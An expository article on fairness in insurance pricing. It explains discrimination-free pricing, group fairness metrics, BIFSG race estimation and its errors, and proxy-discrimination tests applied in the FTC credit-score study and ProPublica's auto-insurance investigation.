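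| Unaware price | $440 | $610 | $474 | $576 | $80 |
| Discrimination-free price | $500 | $550 | $510 | $540 | $100 |
| Ban on using parking | $525 | $525 | $525 | $525 | $117 |

Under the discrimination-free price, street parkers pay $50 more than other customers, which is what street parking adds to their costs. They no longer pay the additional $120 that came from inferring group membership. The gap between the groups falls from $102 to $30, the same gap that the proxy reading of Colorado's statute would allow.

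Banning the use of parking to set prices would close the gap completely, but customers who park on the street would no longer pay for the extra risk, so prices would be further from costs. Pope and Sydnor mainly claim that their method predicts better than restricting contentious factors outright.

The formula also removes the need to decide which factors are proxies or measure the proxy effect first, because the insurer corrects the model's final predictions. A court would otherwise face that problem with a model built from a hundred weak signals. If the trait adds nothing to the predictions, as with ethnicity in the wiring example, the correction changes nothing.

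The correction can even increase what a factor adds to the price. Suppose group B made up only 20% of street parkers and 80% of everyone else. The unaware prices would be $490 for street parkers and $560 for everyone else, so street parkers would pay $70 less even though parking there raises costs. The corrected prices would still be $550 for street parkers and $500 for everyone else. Lindholm and colleagues point out that leaving out gender could hide part of the risk of smoking in the same way.

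### Why group averages still differ

Group B still pays $30 more on average because more of its members park on the street. The correction removes only the effect of inferring the trait, so it would leave the whole $120 gap in the wiring example.

In their discussion paper, Lindholm and colleagues compared this idea with three measures of group fairness from machine learning:

- **Statistical parity:** prices have the same distribution in every group.
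- **Equalised odds:** prices have the same distribution in every group among customers with the same actual claims.
- **Predictive parity:** claims have the same distribution in every group among customers who pay the same price.

The corrected parking prices fail the first because of the $30 gap. They also fail the third because, among customers who pay $550, those in group A cost $450 and those in group B cost $650. They would normally fail the second too, because members of group B would still be more likely to park on the street than members of group A with identical claims.

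The discussion paper shows that a price can fail all three measures even when nobody would call it discriminatory. In its example, one permitted factor sets average claims, a second affects only their variability, and the trait adds no further information about claims. The price still fails statistical parity because the first factor is slightly correlated (0.1) with the trait. It fails predictive parity because knowing the trait as well as the price reveals more about the second factor, and therefore about how variable a customer's claims are.

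A statistical parity rule would also affect some insurers more than others. The insurer in the example would have to stop using the first factor and charge everyone the same, while a competitor whose customers happened to show no correlation could keep using it. Lindholm and colleagues think this would distort the market.

Conditional demographic parity is less strict, since it requires equal average prices only after controlling for accepted risk factors. But it can miss proxies altogether. If the regulator accepts parking as a risk factor, the unaware prices pass, because everyone who parks on the street pays $610 whatever their group. If the regulator doesn't accept parking, only the flat price of $525 passes. Neither version would lead an insurer to the discrimination-free price.

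*Fairness Metrics for Life Insurance* (Krafcheck, Balnozan and Huang, 2026) concludes that insurers usually cannot both match premiums to individual risk and achieve parity between groups. Boonen and colleagues looked for a compromise by combining several pricing models and searching for mixtures in which no measure of accuracy or fairness could improve without another getting worse. They then used a ranking method to select one of these mixtures. The selected mixture gave more balanced results than any single model, but someone still has to decide how much each kind of fairness should count.

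### Who pays for the correction

The discrimination-free price increases the subsidy from group A to group B. Under the unaware price, group A's members paid on average $64 more than they cost, and they now pay $100 more. But the burden is more even within the group. Members of group A who park on the street were paying $160 too much, while those who park off it were paying $40 too much. Now each pays $100 too much, and every member of group B pays $100 too little.

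Any ban on using a trait in pricing implies a subsidy. If an insurer may not charge group B's members the extra $200 they cost, other customers have to pay part of it. Defenders of risk-based pricing will object to the correction, but Lindholm and colleagues assume that the law has already banned the trait. Under the unaware price, the people in group A who pay most are those who resemble group B. The correction spreads the cost across everyone in group A.

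It also gives insurers a reason to avoid some customers. Street parkers cost $610 on average and now pay $550, so the insurer loses $60 on each of them and makes $60 on each of the others. If the share of street parkers rose from 50% to 70%, the insurer would lose an average of $24 per customer until it raised its prices. Insurers might therefore advertise to people with garages. A competitor that didn't have to use the formula could offer those people $450.

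The weights cause a further difficulty, because an insurer would normally use each group's share of its own customers. An insurer with 20% of its customers in group B would charge $440 and $490, while one with 80% would charge $560 and $610, so the same person would pay $120 more at the second insurer. If people tend to buy from whichever company advertises in their neighbourhood, members of group B could still pay more because of their group membership. A regulator could make every insurer use equal weights, but the second insurer would then lose $60 per customer.

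Lindholm and colleagues reply that the choice of weights doesn't matter as long as the insurer uses the same ones for every customer. That is a good answer in the parking example, where changing the weights moves both prices equally, so the difference stays at $50. It is less convincing when a factor affects the groups differently. If street parking added $50 to costs in group A and $90 in group B, the insurer could justify any difference between $50 and $90 by its choice of weights.

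In cases like that, total premiums may also no longer match total costs. The paper illustrates this with a small health insurance portfolio in which women claim more often than men and most smokers are women. Leaving out gender gives expected claims of 0.229 for a smoker and 0.176 for a non-smoker. The corrected figures are 0.200 and 0.184. They imply 110.8 total claims, but the customers made 112, so the insurer would charge about 1% too little. It could fix this by adding the same amount to every price, raising all prices by the same percentage, or increasing the weight on women from 44.8% to 48.3%. Lindholm and colleagues don't think there is one correct choice.

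The correction can move prices further from costs. In the same portfolio, women made 54% of the claims but would pay 48% of total premiums under the unaware price and 46% under the corrected one.

### Causal versions

The discrimination-free price also has a causal interpretation. Suppose an insurer could decide where each customer parks without changing anything else about them. The average cost if everyone parked on the street would be $550, and if everyone parked off it, $500. In the notation of causal inference,

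E[Y | do(X = x)] = h(x)

provided that the weights are the groups' actual shares of customers.

This assumes that group membership can affect both parking and claims, and that parking can affect claims, but that nothing else affects both parking and claims. If street parkers in each group also drive further and the insurer has no mileage data, part of the $50 is a charge for mileage. Lindholm and colleagues reply that the formula still prevents the insurer from using parking to infer the trait, even if the causal interpretation fails. They prefer not to rely on a causal diagram because auto insurers often use more than 50 factors, and it would be hard to establish how they are all related.

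Other researchers use causal graphs to decide how much of a trait's influence to remove. Zhang and colleagues describe a method by Araiza Iturria and colleagues that separates the routes by which a trait affects the price. Suppose past housing discrimination left group B on streets without garages. The discrimination-free price would still include the $50 for street parking, but this method could remove the part of the charge that results from where group B was able to live. *A fair price to pay* (Côté, Côté and Charpentier, 2025) also bases its approach on causal graphs, and according to Boonen and colleagues, it evaluates the fairness of five methods.

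These methods are more flexible, but they need a correct diagram and a decision about which routes are unfair. Experts could disagree about the diagram, and claims data cannot settle which routes are unfair. A regulator might find it easier to check a simple average.

### Missing, partial and private data on the trait

An insurer needs data on the protected trait to use any of these methods, and many insurers don't have it. It also has to use a banned trait to build its model. Lindholm and colleagues reply that the final formula does not take the customer's own trait as an input, so two customers with the same permitted facts always pay the same. That reply does not settle whether race-conscious modelling is lawful.

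Lindholm and colleagues later developed a version for insurers that know the trait for only some customers. They trained a neural network on permitted facts to produce a price for each group and to predict the trait where it was missing. This let them include customers who had not disclosed their group in the training data. On artificial data, the network was about as accurate as a conventional one when all the traits were known. When many were missing, it did much better than a conventional network trained only on customers who had disclosed them. That is promising for insurers that could survey some of their customers, though a test on artificial data cannot show who would respond.

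Zhang and colleagues would keep the trait from the insurer. The insurer would send claims data and permitted facts to a trusted third party, which would hold a scrambled record of each customer's trait. The third party would estimate costs for each group and return the corrected prices without revealing who belonged to which group.

The third party has to account for the scrambling, as the parking example shows. Suppose the records give the wrong group for one in five customers, chosen at random. Among street parkers, those recorded as group A would cost $550 on average and those recorded as group B about $638, although the true figures are $450 and $650. If the third party took the records at face value, street parkers would pay about $138 more than other customers instead of $50, and most of the proxy effect would remain. If it knows that one record in five is wrong, it can calculate the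 true costs and get the correct difference of $50. Zhang and colleagues also provide a method for when the error rate is unknown.

Some combinations of facts and traits never occur, so collecting more data won't help. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of a degree from a girls' college. To calculate the corrected price, the insurer needs the expected cost of insuring a man with that degree, but no such men exist. The insurer could drop education from the model, or assume that costs for men and women differ by the same percentage whatever their education, but it can't check that assumption.

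This also leaves room for manipulation. When the weights are the groups' actual shares, the discrimination-free price is calculated in the same way as a partial dependence plot, a common tool for explaining models. Huang (2026), in *When algorithms set your premium*, reports work by the statistician Giles Hooker showing that someone could make a discriminatory model pass an audit based on such plots by changing its predictions only for combinations of characteristics that never appear in real data. Actual prices would stay the same. An insurer could use a similar trick to influence its corrected prices, because they depend partly on predictions that can never be checked against claims.

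A correct formula also cannot fix a poor model. If an insurer has few customers from a small minority, its estimates of their costs may be badly wrong. Lindholm and colleagues exclude this kind of discrimination from their definition.

### Two alternatives from 2026

Two recent proposals would prevent customers who park off the street from subsidizing those who park on it. *α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) requires every class of customers with the same permitted facts to cover its own expected claims. Within each class, the lowest premium must be at least a fraction α of the highest, and a regulator could choose α. If α is 0, the insurer charges the best-estimate price. If α is 0.9, street parkers in group A pay about $562 and those in group B about $625.

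If α is 1, everyone who parks on the street pays $610. Zhang and colleagues regard this as full solidarity between the groups, but it is the same unaware price that Lindholm and colleagues set out to correct. Any lower value of α lets the insurer openly charge customers by group, so this approach is of little use where the law bans that completely.

*Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing* (Miao and Pesenti, 2026) requires that a small change in the protected trait not affect the price. The paper looks for the smallest adjustment to the probabilities in the insurer's model that achieves this. The method can handle several protected traits at once, as well as premiums that include a margin for unusually large losses. It treats a category such as ethnicity as a smooth numerical scale, which is mathematically convenient but hard to interpret.

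Miao and Pesenti also keep expected losses the same for each set of permitted facts, to avoid cross-subsidies. This condition appears to leave the prices at $440 and $610 for an insurer that charges the expected loss. The three proposals therefore differ over who should pay the extra cost of insuring group B. Lindholm and colleagues would spread it across all customers, while the newer methods would keep it among customers with the same permitted facts.

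### From expected costs to market prices

These formulas mainly concern expected costs, but a premium also includes a markup for expenses and profit. Some insurers set the markup partly by how likely a customer is to leave, a practice known as price optimisation. Suppose an insurer uses the corrected prices of $500 and $550, then adds $80 for customers who rarely shop around. If that describes 70% of group B and 30% of group A, the gap between the groups' average premiums grows by 0.4 × $80 = $32, and correcting the cost model does not prevent this.

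An insurer also cannot equalise both prices and markups across groups whose costs differ. If women cost $500 to insure, men cost $700, and everyone pays $750, the insurer makes $250 on each woman and $50 on each man.

Fei Huang, an actuarial researcher at UNSW Business School, and Hajime Shimao studied these effects using French auto insurance data. Slides from the Actuaries Institute (2024) describe an early version of the study. The researchers estimated costs from 100,000 policies, with gender as the protected trait. They then simulated customers' choices using earlier studies of how people respond to insurance prices, and calculated the most profitable price for each customer.

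Women paid lower prices on average but higher markups. Fairness rules for the cost model narrowed the gap in prices and widened the gap in markups. A rule that made men's and women's average prices equal produced a very large gap in markups. The published version, *Welfare implications of fair and accountable insurance pricing* (2026), uses two French datasets and reports the same conflict between fair prices and fair markups.

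The early version also found that making the cost model 0.5% less accurate could reduce both profit and consumer welfare by 5%. According to UNSW Business School's *A four-step framework*, Huang said in June 2026 that a loss of accuracy below 1% could cut profit by between 3% and just over 4%, with some customers gaining and others losing. These findings matter for the discrimination-free price because it is less accurate than the unaware price whenever there is a proxy effect to remove.

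These numbers depend heavily on the simulated market. A ban on price optimisation made both the insurer and its customers worse off when the researchers modelled a monopoly, but it could benefit both men and women when they assumed competition.

A regulator could instead change insurers' incentives and leave the pricing formula to them. *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (2025) simulated competing health insurers under a tax on unfair prices that an algorithm adjusted. Social welfare was about 11% higher than in the unregulated market and 10% higher than under a simpler tax with fixed brackets. But the simulation assumed that low-risk customers respond little to price. If they readily left when prices rose, as the usual account of adverse selection assumes, the tax might work less well.

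## Whether race can be estimated well enough to test for it

To compare the approval rates of Black and white applicants, a regulator has to know which applicants are Black and which are white. Insurers rarely have this information. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) explains that they can collect it under certain conditions, but legal prohibitions and customers' reluctance to answer often prevent this. According to the paper, New York's regulator does not expect insurers to collect more data on protected traits just for testing, and lets them infer the traits by accepted statistical methods. Colorado's statute does not require insurers to ask either. US lenders have a similar problem because they generally may not ask about race, except for mortgages, where federal law requires them to collect it.

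The usual solution is to estimate race with BIFSG, the method that Colorado's draft test prescribes.

### How BIFSG works

BIFSG applies Bayes' rule to a person's name and address:

P(race | first name, surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(place | race)

The first term on the right is the share of people with that surname who are of a given race. The second is the share of people of that race who have that first name, and the third is the share who live in that place. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the insurer multiplies the three terms for each race, then scales the results to add up to 100%.

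Suppose that 40% of people with a customer's surname are Black and 60% are white. The first name is equally common in both groups, and the neighbourhood holds three times as large a share of the Black population as of the white population. Then:

Black: 0.4 × 1 × 3 = 1.2

White: 0.6 × 1 × 1 = 0.6

The probability that the customer is Black is 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or about 67%, and the probability that the customer is white is about 33%. The neighbourhood can still be mostly white. If the country has five white people for every Black person, this neighbourhood has five white residents for every three Black ones.

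First names can change the result considerably. If this person's first name were twice as common among white people as among Black people, the estimate would fall to 50%. *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023) notes that Black and white Americans often share surnames but have distinctive first names.

The Colorado Division of Insurance's draft defines BIFSG as a method "developed by the RAND corporation", which is only partly right. In 2008 and 2009, Marc Elliott of RAND and colleagues published the earlier version, BISG, which uses only surnames and addresses, for health care research. Voicu (2018), in *Using First Name Information to Improve Race and Ethnicity Classification*, added first names. This matters because many validation studies test BISG, not the method in Colorado's draft.

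### The independence assumption and missing names

Multiplying the terms assumes that surname, first name and place are unrelated among people of the same race. Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, point out that this assumption may fail for Asian Americans, because people of Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese descent tend to have different surnames and live in different places. For a customer called Nguyen in a Vietnamese neighbourhood, BIFSG uses the share of all Asian Americans who live there. The share of Asian Americans called Nguyen who live there is probably much higher, so the formula understates the chance that the customer is Asian. Relatives who share a surname and live near each other cause a similar problem.

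The method also depends on lists of names. In April 2026 the Census Bureau released figures for 156,620 surnames and, for the first time, 53,616 first names. Each occurs at least 100 times in the 2020 census. About 10% of Americans have a surname that is not on the list. Dasanaike and Imai found that in North Carolina and Florida, 16% to 18% of Asian voters and 10% to 12% of Hispanic voters had unlisted surnames, compared with 6% to 11% of white voters. For people with unlisted surnames, standard BISG falls back on the racial mix of the neighbourhood.

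Dasanaike and Imai trained a model to infer race from a person's full name, including names absent from its training data. Among North Carolina voters with unlisted surnames, it cut the average error in a neighbourhood's estimated Hispanic share from 12.2 percentage points to 3.0. Better methods can therefore fix part of the problem, but an insurer that has to use standard BIFSG would not benefit.

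### Error rates by group

Some Southern states record voters' self-reported race, which lets researchers check the estimates. The newest study, *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026), applied BISG to Florida's voters. Assigning each voter the single most likely race (a hard label) overstated the white share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities instead understated both shares, but only by 1.4 and 0.8 points respectively.

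Xin and colleagues tested BIFSG itself on 1.85 million North Carolina voters. The percentages below follow from their counts.

| Self-reported group | Voters | BIFSG label correct | BIFSG label white |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 91% | 91% |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 79% | 13% |
| Black | 433,825 | 65% | 32% |
| Asian | 31,452 | 57% | 21% |
| Other | 54,639 | 13% | 41% |

BIFSG labelled 81% of all these voters correctly, but labelling everyone white would have been correct for 67% of them. It misclassified almost a third of Black voters as white.

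Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor (2025), in *STRATA*, reached similar results with 981,288 voters in Florida, Georgia and North Carolina. Their version of BIFSG returned an estimate for only 77.5% of the voters because it skipped people with unlisted names. It correctly labelled 86% of the voters it had an estimate for, but classed 31% of non-white voters as white. Their own method, which adds neighbourhood income and learns from the spelling of names, reduced that figure to 18%. They work for the company that developed the method, so an independent test would be useful.

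*Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) reports that BIFSG's AUC on patient records ranged from 0.94 for Hispanic patients to 0.68 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. Colorado's draft has no category for that last group, so the test could not detect discrimination against them.

### How errors distort a measured gap

Recall the life insurer that approved 90% of 8,000 white applicants and 84% of 2,000 Black applicants. Suppose that BIFSG labels a third of the Black applicants as white and 7% of the white applicants as Black, which is close to its record in North Carolina. About 30% of the applicants with a Black label are then white, and about 8% of those with a white label are Black. If mislabelled applicants have the same chance of approval as others of their race, the measured gap is

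6 × (1 − 0.30 − 0.08) ≈ 3.7 percentage points

The true gap exceeds the draft's 5-point threshold, but the measured gap does not, so testing would stop. The draft enters race as separate yes-or-no variables, which suggests hard labels, meaning that each person is assigned a single race rather than a probability for each. Chasalow and colleagues show that within any one place, imperfect hard labels always make the measured gap smaller than the true one, if names have no bearing on the outcome once race and place are known.

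Price differences between places can instead make a racial gap look larger than it is. Suppose an auto insurer charges $120 in a district that is 70% Black and $100 in an equally large district that is 70% white, and that all other residents of each district are white or Black, respectively. Black customers pay $114 on average and white customers pay $106, a gap of $8. If names reveal little about race, BIFSG labels everyone in the first district Black and everyone in the second white, and the gap appears to be $20.

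Xin and colleagues found this effect in real premiums. They matched North Carolina voters to average auto insurance quotes for a standard driver of their age and sex in their zip code. Quotes were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters using self-reported race, but $3.42 higher using BIFSG labels. Mislabelling alone would have cut the gap to $1.71, but the gap grew because the errors varied with the racial make-up of zip codes, which was also related to premiums. For Asian voters, the measured gap shrank from $2.04 to $1.77.

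Errors also vary with income. Dasanaike and Imai found that, among voters with unlisted surnames, BISG did worst for white voters in the poorest neighbourhoods and for Black and Hispanic voters in the richest ones. An audit could therefore mistake differences between rich and poor customers for differences between races, or the reverse.

Using probabilities instead of labels solves some of these problems. In the two-district example, an auditor could count each customer in the first district as 70% Black and 30% white, and each customer in the second as the reverse. This gives the correct gap of $8, because the price depends only on place. But probabilities can hide a gap completely. Suppose 300 life insurance applicants all have the 67% estimate from earlier, and 200 of them are Black. The insurer approves 84% of the Black applicants and 90% of the white ones, or 258 people in all. Since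 everyone has the same probabilities, the weighted approval rate is 86% for both groups, and the 6-point gap disappears.

*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) proves that this problem is general. If one dataset links names and places to decisions and another links them to race, combining them usually gives only a range of possible gaps, however large the datasets are. The 42 declined applicants among the 300 might all be Black, which would put the Black approval rate 21 points below the white rate, or all white, which would put it 42 points above.

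The range of possible racial gaps narrows as the estimates of race become more certain. When Kallus and colleagues tried to measure racial gaps in mortgage approvals, the ranges were wide and always included zero. But they had inferred race from county and income, which reveal much less about race than a full name and address. In a second study, on blood thinner doses, genetic data predicted race well enough to show that the dosing algorithm served Asian patients worse.

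An auditor can get a single figure by adding an assumption. One method, BIRDiE, compares people with different surnames in the same place and assumes that surnames are related to the outcome only through race. This assumption may be reasonable for many Black and white customers, but less so for Asian customers, whose surnames also reflect which country their families came from.

Errors in estimated race also make it harder to find the variables behind a gap. In the parking example, if one in five group labels were wrong, the coefficient would shift by about $32 instead of $120, so the test would miss about three-quarters of the proxy effect.

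Finally, the results look more precise than they are. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for BIFSG Disparity Estimates*, by Derby, Dowd and Mortenson, shows that the standard errors from ordinary regression software ignore the uncertainty in estimating race, and proposes a resampling method that includes it.

### Asking customers or matching records

The simplest alternative is to ask people their race and let them decline to answer, which a state could allow for testing alone. An insurer could ask after it has made its decision and keep the answers away from underwriters. But many people don't answer. Chalavadi and colleagues report that only about a quarter of borrowers in the Paycheck Protection Program, a federal pandemic loan scheme, disclosed their race. If the people who answer differ from those who don't, their answers give a misleading picture of everyone who was asked.

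But an insurer wouldn't need an answer from everyone. It could use a well-designed survey of a few thousand customers to measure how often BIFSG errs, then correct for those errors. In the life insurance example, if the survey found the 30% and 8% error rates, the insurer could divide the measured gap of 3.7 points by 0.62 to recover the true gap of 6 points. The correction works only if the errors are unrelated to approval, which the survey could also check.

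A trusted third party could instead hold the data on race. The insurer would send it names, addresses and decisions, and get back only the average result for each group. Xin and colleagues favour this approach and think it could often be more reliable than estimating race. A UK government body also discussed it in 2023. A similar arrangement could support the pricing models that learn from privacy-protected traits. The third party still needs a good source of self-reported race. Voter files are one possibility, but registered voters tend to be older and more settled than other adults.

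Encrypted matching would reduce the need to trust the third party. The insurer and the holder of the race data would convert names and addresses into codes, match the codes, and calculate group averages without showing each other the underlying records. This would protect the records during the test, but someone would still have to collect the race data first. Averages for very small groups could also reveal an individual's race or result, so the system would have to suppress those averages.

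Insurers object both to asking customers their race and to estimating it. Erin Collins of NAMIC complained that insurers would have to ask customers about traits they did not want to know. Insurers can also cite a 2013 lending case in which the US consumer finance regulator used BISG, and which led Ally, a bank, to pay $80 million to minority borrowers over the price of auto loans. Republican staff on a House committee later called such work "junk science". The American Academy of Actuaries is more moderate, suggesting that insurers could use several methods of estimating race and consider a reasonable range of results.

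The privacy objection is that a list of customers' races could leak, or that an insurer could use it to discriminate. Customers may also be reluctant to answer because they don't know how the insurer will use the information. These are good reasons to separate the data from underwriting and limit how long anyone keeps them. They are weaker reasons to prefer BIFSG, which also records a supposed race for each customer, but without asking the customer and with the wrong label for about a third of Black people. A third party that returns only averages addresses much of the concern about misuse and also answers Collins, since the insurer never learns anyone's race.

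### How much error is tolerable

Whether race can be estimated well enough depends on how the test result will be used. An insurer choosing between two models can tolerate a lot of error, because it applies the same race labels to the same customers for both models. If one model has a true gap of $60 and the other $20, the errors in the life insurance example would shrink these to about $37 and $12, and the insurer would still choose the model with the smaller gap. The comparison is less reliable if one model relies much more on location than the other, since errors could then inflate its measured gap.

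A regulator can also use BIFSG to decide which insurers to examine more closely, but has to account for its errors when setting the threshold. With the error rates above, a measured gap of 5 points corresponds to a true gap of about 8, so a regulator who wanted to catch true gaps of 5 points would have to investigate measured gaps of about 3. For auto insurance, where the bias can go the other way, no single adjustment would work for every company.

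Xin and colleagues think regulators should treat tests based on estimated race as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination. Fining an insurer requires stronger evidence. A regulator could require that the gap remain too large under several methods of estimating race, after allowing for uncertainty, or could confirm the gap with a sample of customers who reported their own race.

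BIFSG is least suitable for deciding who should get compensation. If the life insurer compensated every declined applicant whom BIFSG labeled Black, it would miss a third of the Black applicants it had declined and pay some white applicants. Chalavadi and colleagues warn against using even their own, more accurate method for decisions about individuals.

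## Whether the tests find proxy discrimination in real premiums

Perfect data on race would not be enough to determine whether a model uses proxies. The last stage of Colorado's draft tests for them by adding race to a regression and checking whether a factor's coefficient changes. The meaning of that change depends on the kind of regression and, more importantly, on whether the outcome is customers' claims or the insurer's prices.

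### What a coefficient shift measures

In a linear regression, the coefficient shift follows an exact formula:

shift = trait's coefficient × factor's association with the trait

With the other variables held constant, the trait's coefficient is the difference the trait makes to the outcome, and the association is how much more likely people with the factor are to have the trait. In the parking example these are $200 and 0.6, which multiply to give the $120 shift. Economists call this shift omitted-variable bias. Huang and Hooker (2026) note in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* that Colorado's draft relies on it without using the name.

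The shift is zero only if one of the two terms is exactly zero. That almost never happens in real data, because even a factor unrelated to race in the population will differ slightly between groups by chance. The Colorado Division of Insurance's draft applies to any difference, however small, so it could catch almost every external variable.

For approvals, the draft uses logistic regression, in which a coefficient can shift even if the factor and the trait are completely unrelated. Suppose two groups are equally large and have the same mix of credit scores:

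| Credit score | Group A approved | Group B approved | Everyone approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Lower | 75% | 25% | 50% |

Within each group, a lower credit score cuts the odds of approval by 67% (from 9 to 3 in group A, and from 1 to 1/3 in group B). In the two groups combined, it cuts them by only 57%, from 2.33 to 1. Adding group membership to the regression therefore changes the coefficient from −0.85 to −1.10, even though credit scores are unrelated to group membership. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. An insurer could avoid it by comparing approval rates instead of odds. A lower score reduces the approval rate by 15 percentage points in group A and 25 in group B, and the average of these, 20 points, is also the reduction in the two groups combined.

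### Claims or prices

The draft's regressions use the insurer's own decisions and prices as the outcome, which changes what a shift means. The insurer in the parking example charges everyone $440, plus $170 for street parking. Because the insurer doesn't know who belongs to the group, the coefficient on group membership is zero once the regression includes parking, and so the shift is zero.

| Outcome | Parking coefficient without group | Parking coefficient with group | Shift |
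|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's claims cost | $170 | $50 | $120 |
| Insurer's price | $170 | $170 | $0 |

The insurer still charges street parkers $120 for resembling group B, but an auditor can find this only by looking at what customers cost the insurer.

If a coefficient shifts in a regression on prices, the regression must have missed something about how the insurer sets them, such as an unlisted factor that varies with race. That could be worth investigating, but it doesn't make the flagged factor a proxy. In the earlier life insurance example, the credit score's coefficient shifted because Black applicants fared worse than white applicants with similar scores, and something other than the score caused that part of the gap.

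### Models without coefficients

XGBoost has no coefficients to compare, so the draft has the insurer fit new regressions to the model's results instead. These regressions can miss how the model combines factors. In the earlier example of northern and southern renters and owners, the XGBoost price was $560 in the two classes where group B made up 80% of customers and $440 in the two where it made up 20%, so group B paid $72 more on average. But neither district nor renting affects the average price by itself, so a regression with a separate effect for each gives both a coefficient of zero, whether or not it includes group membership. The test would flag neither factor, even though the whole gap comes from using them together to infer the group.

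Some alternative tests don't need coefficients. An auditor can train a second model to predict the trait from the insurer's data, but Huang and Hooker point out that success would show only that the data could stand in for the trait. *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (2026) instead measures how much each protected group's share varies between price classes. This measure would detect the 80% and 20% in this example, but also the same percentages in the wiring example, where nobody used a proxy.

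An auditor with data on claims and the trait could calculate the discrimination-free price for the same customers and compare it with what they pay. Here that price would be $500 for everyone, so the auditor would find that XGBoost adds or subtracts $60 by inferring each customer's group.

### The 2007 credit-score study

The Federal Trade Commission ran the shift test on claims as part of a study of auto insurance that Congress had ordered. FTC (2007) found that 26% of African Americans had credit-based insurance scores in the lowest tenth, and 3% in the highest tenth. Differences in neighbourhood income, age and gender explained little of this pattern.

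The study first found that scores predicted claims among people of the same race, so they could not be working only as a proxy for race. It then checked whether claims differed between racial groups after accounting for other risk factors, because a score can gain predictive power as a proxy for race only if they do. Insurers paid out 48% more to African Americans than to white customers for bodily injury, 43% more for collision and 63% more for comprehensive cover, which includes theft.

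The FTC predicted claims with and without controls for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income. The table gives the ratio of predicted claims for people in the lowest tenth of scores to predicted claims for people in the highest tenth.

| Cover | Without the controls | With the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily injury | 2.20 | 2.10 |
| Collision | 2.03 | 1.93 |
| Comprehensive | 1.95 | 1.74 |

The FTC found no proxy effect for damage to other people's property. The large change for comprehensive cover is less reliable because the study had no good measure of how theft varies between areas, and race may have reflected some of that variation.

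Using credit scores raised African Americans' predicted claims by 10% on average, or by 8.9% when the FTC took the effect of scores from the model with controls. For Hispanics, the increases were 4.2% and 3.5%. The FTC attributed the differences, 1.1 and 0.7 percentage points, to scores acting as a proxy. If an African American customer would have paid $1,000 without credit scoring, scores would have added about $100, including about $11 from the proxy effect.

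The Consumer Federation of America (2007) took this as confirmation that scoring was a proxy for race, while the FTC emphasised how small the effect was. Both descriptions fit the numbers. Prince and Schwarcz's definition sets no minimum effect, so the $11 could count as proxy discrimination. But banning this kind of proxy would leave most of the extra cost in place. The FTC also found small proxy effects for three of the four other rating factors it could test, including the claims record of the customer's area, so credit scores were not unusual.

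The FTC then tried to build a fairer score. A model that controlled for race, ethnicity and income used 13 of the ordinary model's 15 credit variables, predicted claims about as well and produced nearly the same racial differences. Another model left out variables that predicted race. It cut the share of African Americans in the lowest tenth of scores from 27% to 14%, but it predicted claims much less well. The FTC found no readily available way to narrow the gap without losing accuracy, though it accepted that someone else might find one.

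The study's main weakness is its data. According to the trade news site insideARM, they came from five insurers with 27% of the market and covered 2000 and 2001. Pamela Jones Harbour, the only commissioner to dissent, doubted the integrity of the dataset, and the Consumer Federation of America complained that the industry had handpicked it. The study's data on race were better than most, since they came largely from Social Security records and avoided many of the errors that Xin and colleagues found in estimates from names and addresses. But a study of credit scores from 2000 is weak evidence about a current model with hundreds of inputs.

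### Why loss ratios cannot rule out proxies

The FTC also compared loss ratios, which are claims paid divided by premiums. The ratio was 62% for white customers, 67% for Asian customers, 80% for African American customers and 81% for Hispanic customers. Insurers therefore paid out more per dollar of premium to African American and Hispanic customers than to white ones.

This is good evidence that Black and Hispanic customers as a group were not paying too much for their risk, but it does not rule out the use of proxies. In the parking example, group B costs the insurer $640 and pays $576, a loss ratio of 111%, while group A costs $410 and pays $474, a ratio of 86%. Using parking to infer group membership accounts for $72 of the $102 gap in average prices, even though the loss ratios make group B look favoured. When a factor reveals the trait imperfectly, the price reflects only part of the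 difference in cost, so the group that costs more can have the higher loss ratio even while the insurer uses a proxy against it.

### ProPublica's investigation

Later studies have mostly looked at prices. In 2017 the investigative news organisation ProPublica and the magazine Consumer Reports compared auto insurance quotes in minority and white neighbourhoods with similar claims costs. ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* explains that they asked every state for insurers' claims by zip code, but only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas supplied them. To isolate the effect of location, the journalists used quotes for one customer, a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit and no accidents, driving a 2016 Toyota Camry.

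In Illinois, 33 of 34 insurers charged over 10% more on average in minority zip codes than in white ones of similar risk. Nine of 18 insurers did so in Texas, as did eight of 21 in California, where the difference appeared only in the riskiest zip codes. In Missouri, ProPublica found that 21 of 25 insurers had disparities that risk did not seem to justify. Within Chicago, where the law requires each insurer to charge a single price for bodily injury cover, only eight insurers had a difference of over 10%.

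Writing for the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, Lynch (2017) objected in *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* that ProPublica had compared the losses of all drivers in an area with the premium of a single kind of driver. Insurance Journal reported that regulators in California and Illinois also criticised the study.

The objection is reasonable, and coverage limits show how it could matter. If an accident injures someone and the bill is $60,000, a driver with a $25,000 limit costs the insurer $25,000, while the teacher, whose policy pays up to $100,000 per person, costs it the full $60,000. If people in minority zip codes tend to buy less coverage, average claims there will understate the cost of insuring the teacher. California's claims data avoided this problem by counting only what a minimum policy would pay. Disparities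 in California were generally smaller than in Illinois and Missouri, though California also regulates rates more strictly.

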